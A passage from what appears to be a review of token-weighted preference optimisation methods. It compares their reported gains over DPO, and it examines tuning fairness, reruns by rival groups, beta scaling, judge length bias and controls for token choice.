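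GAW-PO's lead of 0.97 points at a beta of 0.1 may come largely from its learning rate. Dutulescu and colleagues trained GAW-PO at a learning rate of 0.00001 and the DPO baseline at 0.000002, the rate they used for most baselines. When they compared the two methods across values of beta, they used the higher rate for both, and the methods performed similarly at high values. The case for GAW-PO therefore depends on the low values of beta, where DPO collapses and GAW-PO does not.

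Controlling for unequal tuning means giving every method the same search over beta and learning rate, choosing the settings on separate validation data, and training each method several times with its best settings. This is simple but takes a lot of compute, and none of the four papers does all of it. Their error bars also leave out part of the variation. The three evaluations by Huang and colleagues use the same trained models, so their intervals cover the sampling of answers and the judge's inconsistency, but not the variation between training runs.

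### Reruns by other groups

Several of these comparisons double as independent tests of older methods, because the group that ran the method had not invented it. The table gives each method's difference from DPO in the same setup:

| Method | Rerun by | Measure | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGDPO | Saini and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | +1.7 (Qwen), +1.6 (Llama) |
| TGDPO | *Se-DPO* | The same | +1.9 (Llama) |
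| SparsePO | Saini and colleagues | The same | +1.4 (Qwen), +1.0 (Llama) |
| SePO | Saini and colleagues | The same | +0.9 (Qwen), +0.3 (Llama) |
| OTPO | Huang and colleagues | The same | +3.2 (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) |
| TI-DPO | Huang and colleagues | The same | −14.0 (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) |
| TIS-DPO | Dutulescu and colleagues | Average of 11 benchmarks | +0.3 |
| TI-DPO | Dutulescu and colleagues | The same | −0.1 |
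| AAO | Dutulescu and colleagues | The same | −0.5 |

Most of the gains remain here but are smaller than first reported. OTPO beat DPO by 5.3 points in the experiments of Li and colleagues and by 3.2 here. SePO's win rate was nearly twice DPO's in its own paper, but here its lead is within the noise. TIS-DPO raised the share of safe answers by 22 points in its own paper. On mathematics, code and general knowledge it gained 0.3, which is about one and a half standard errors if the benchmarks vary independently. The method may suit safety better because a few words often decide whether an answer is harmful.

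TGDPO has the most consistent record, with two groups reporting gains of 1.6 to 1.9 points. However, Saini and colleagues may have tested a different method, because they describe their version as a per-token KL regulariser. That sounds more like TDPO than TGDPO, which multiplies beta by a function of token rewards.

These reruns are not neutral, because each group was promoting a rival method and had little reason to get the best results from an older one. Some also changed the method they were rerunning. Dutulescu and colleagues left out TI-DPO's triplet loss and replaced AAO's learned thresholds with fixed ones. A fair comparison would require a group with no method of its own to run them all.

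### Beta and the balance between the two responses

An unscaled mask acts much like a lower beta, so plain DPO with a lower beta might do as well as frequency-hard DPO. Saini and colleagues tried betas of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 and settled on 0.01 for both DPO and their own method. Since that was the lowest value they tried, DPO's best value may be lower still. With the Llama 3 tokenizer, the mask covers about 36 per cent of the tokens in UltraFeedback responses, so frequency-hard DPO with a beta of 0.01 is roughly equivalent to DPO with a beta of 0.0064. A DPO run at 0.005 would test this explanation. But the scores for the other mask sizes do not fit it well, because masking 25 types should have had a milder version of the same effect, yet it lowered the win rate.

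Christopoulou and colleagues rule out this explanation for MaPO on film reviews by comparing across values of beta, and Dutulescu and colleagues do the same for GAW-PO. Se-DPO and AttentionPO use weights that average 1, so the scale of beta is nominally unchanged, but ruling out the explanation would still require a matching search over beta for the DPO baseline.

Weights can also shift the balance between raising the chosen response and lowering the rejected one. A control isolates this effect by giving every token in a response the same weight while keeping the response's total weight the same as under the method. Li and colleagues ran a close version of this control for OTPO, and Dutulescu and colleagues ran the control itself for GAW-PO. In both cases, the shift in balance accounted for most of the benefit.

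The balance may also help explain why TIS-DPO gained so little in its rerun. In the original method, a pair whose label looks wrong can get low weights on every token, so the whole pair counts for less. Dutulescu and colleagues normalised the weights within each response, which removes this effect and leaves only the differences between tokens. The change of task could equally explain the small gain. Training the original and normalised versions on the same safety data would show whether normalisation is responsible.

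### Longer answers and the judge's taste

Language-model judges tend to favour long answers. With ArmoRM labels, Se-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 21 per cent longer than DPO's, but correcting for length reduces its lead only from 9.8 points to 9.2, so length seems to explain little of the lead on this benchmark.

Answer length may explain more of AttentionPO's gains. On the model with only supervised fine-tuning, AttentionPO led DPO by 3.5 points in raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, but this lead disappeared after correcting for length. On Arena-Hard, where Huang and colleagues report only raw win rates for this model, AttentionPO's answers averaged 1,157 tokens and DPO's averaged 921. They argue that verbosity does not explain the gains, because the starting model wrote even longer answers and won only about 10 per cent of its comparisons. This shows that length alone is not enough to win,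 but a good answer could still benefit from being a quarter longer. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AttentionPO's answers were only 4 per cent longer than DPO's, and it did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard. Length-corrected Arena-Hard scores for both models would help test whether length explains these results.

Saini and colleagues rightly report length-controlled win rates on both benchmarks, but their main tables don't include answer lengths. The lengths would be useful because the mask also covers the end-of-response marker.

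An automatic judge can also favour certain styles, and correcting for length does not remove that bias. Training pairs come from one automatic ranker and the evaluation from another, so a method can gain by fitting preferences that the two share. The MT-Bench scores in *Se-DPO* suggest this may have happened. With PairRM labels, the model scored between 9.4 and 9.6 in writing, roleplay, science and the humanities, but 4.5 in reasoning, 4.6 in coding and 3.9 in mathematics. The paper attributes the low average to these last three categories. It does not give the same breakdown for DPO, so we cannot tell whether Se-DPO made the model worse in them or the model was already weak there.

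Changing the ranker is a partial control. *Se-DPO* does this, and its gains on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard appear with both ArmoRM and PairRM labels. Tasks with checkable answers are a stronger control because scoring them doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. Dutulescu and colleagues used such tasks throughout, and Christopoulou and colleagues used them for code. On these tasks, their gains over DPO at ordinary settings are much smaller than those in judged comparisons, or absent. The remaining control is a blind human comparison of the trained models' answers, but all four papers evaluate their models automatically.

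### Whether the choice of tokens matters

A token-weighting method can outperform DPO for sound reasons without identifying the right tokens. The cleanest test of whether the choice of tokens matters would be to shuffle the weights among tokens and check whether the improvement remains.

As a control, Saini and colleagues masked 50 random token types. The trained model scored 50.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B, about the same as DPO's 50.4, which they take as support for masking frequent types. But most of the vocabulary's more than 128,000 types are rare. If the random types came from the whole vocabulary, masking them would remove almost none of the text, whereas masking the frequent types removes more than a third of it. The control matches the number of types but not the number of tokens. A fairer version would mask a random 36 per cent of the positions in each response. A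 softer variant, which gives rarer types gradually larger weights, reached only 50.6 per cent, although it rests on the same idea that frequent words carry less of the preference.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closer to the right test, although they present it as a study of transfer between models. They trained each of their two Llama-3 models with attention weights from the other:

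| Model trained | Source of the weights | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Equal weights (DPO) | 49.0% | 54.0% |
| | Its own attention | 60.8% | 52.1% |
| | The weaker model's attention | 48.5% | 45.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | Equal weights (DPO) | 22.9% | 38.5% |
| | Its own attention | 21.6% | 49.7% |
| | The stronger model's attention | 27.0% | 58.2% |

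The loss and the average weight are the same whichever model supplies the attention. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, weights from the weaker model eliminated the gain on AlpacaEval 2 and clearly lowered the score on Arena-Hard. Weights from the stronger model improved the other policy by 5.4 and 8.5 points. This is good evidence that the weights themselves matter, and it fits the idea that a better judge attends to better tokens. But the two sets of weights may also differ in how uneven they are, and only a run with shuffled weights would rule that out as the cause.

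Together with GAW-PO's 2.1-point lead over a constant weight and ConfPO's lead over a random selection, this makes it likely that some choices of tokens are better than others. The best tokens to train on are not necessarily the ones that decided the preference, since a token can also be useful because the model is uncertain about it or because changing it does little damage elsewhere.

### One set of prompts and small models

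The comparisons by Saini and colleagues, *Se-DPO* and Huang and colleagues all use UltraFeedback prompts or pairs built from them, so their agreement may partly depend on that dataset. Repeating the comparison on data from another source would test whether it does. In UltraFeedback, people ask general questions and the chosen answer is often the fuller one. A method that suits such data may not suit pairs that differ by a single wrong number. Dutulescu and colleagues trained on the preference data for OLMo 3, and the safety, dialogue and summary experiments with TIS-DPO and SparsePO also use other datasets. But each of those papers mainly tests its own method, so they do not show whether the ranking of methods on UltraFeedback holds on other data.

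The models in these four papers have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Yang and colleagues went up to 13 billion with SePO. Huang and colleagues list the lack of larger models as a limitation, which they attribute to the computing required. Token weights could add less to a larger model, because it may learn from whole-response labels which parts of an answer were wrong. However, a larger model may also supply better weights, as the exchange of attention between the two Llama models suggests. *Se-DPO* covers models of 2, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the gains over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 are smaller for the two small ones. But only the 8-billion model had full fine-tuning with Se-DPO, so the trend could come from LoRA. A clean test would train DPO and one weighting method at several sizes within a single model family, with the same data and a separate search for beta at each size.
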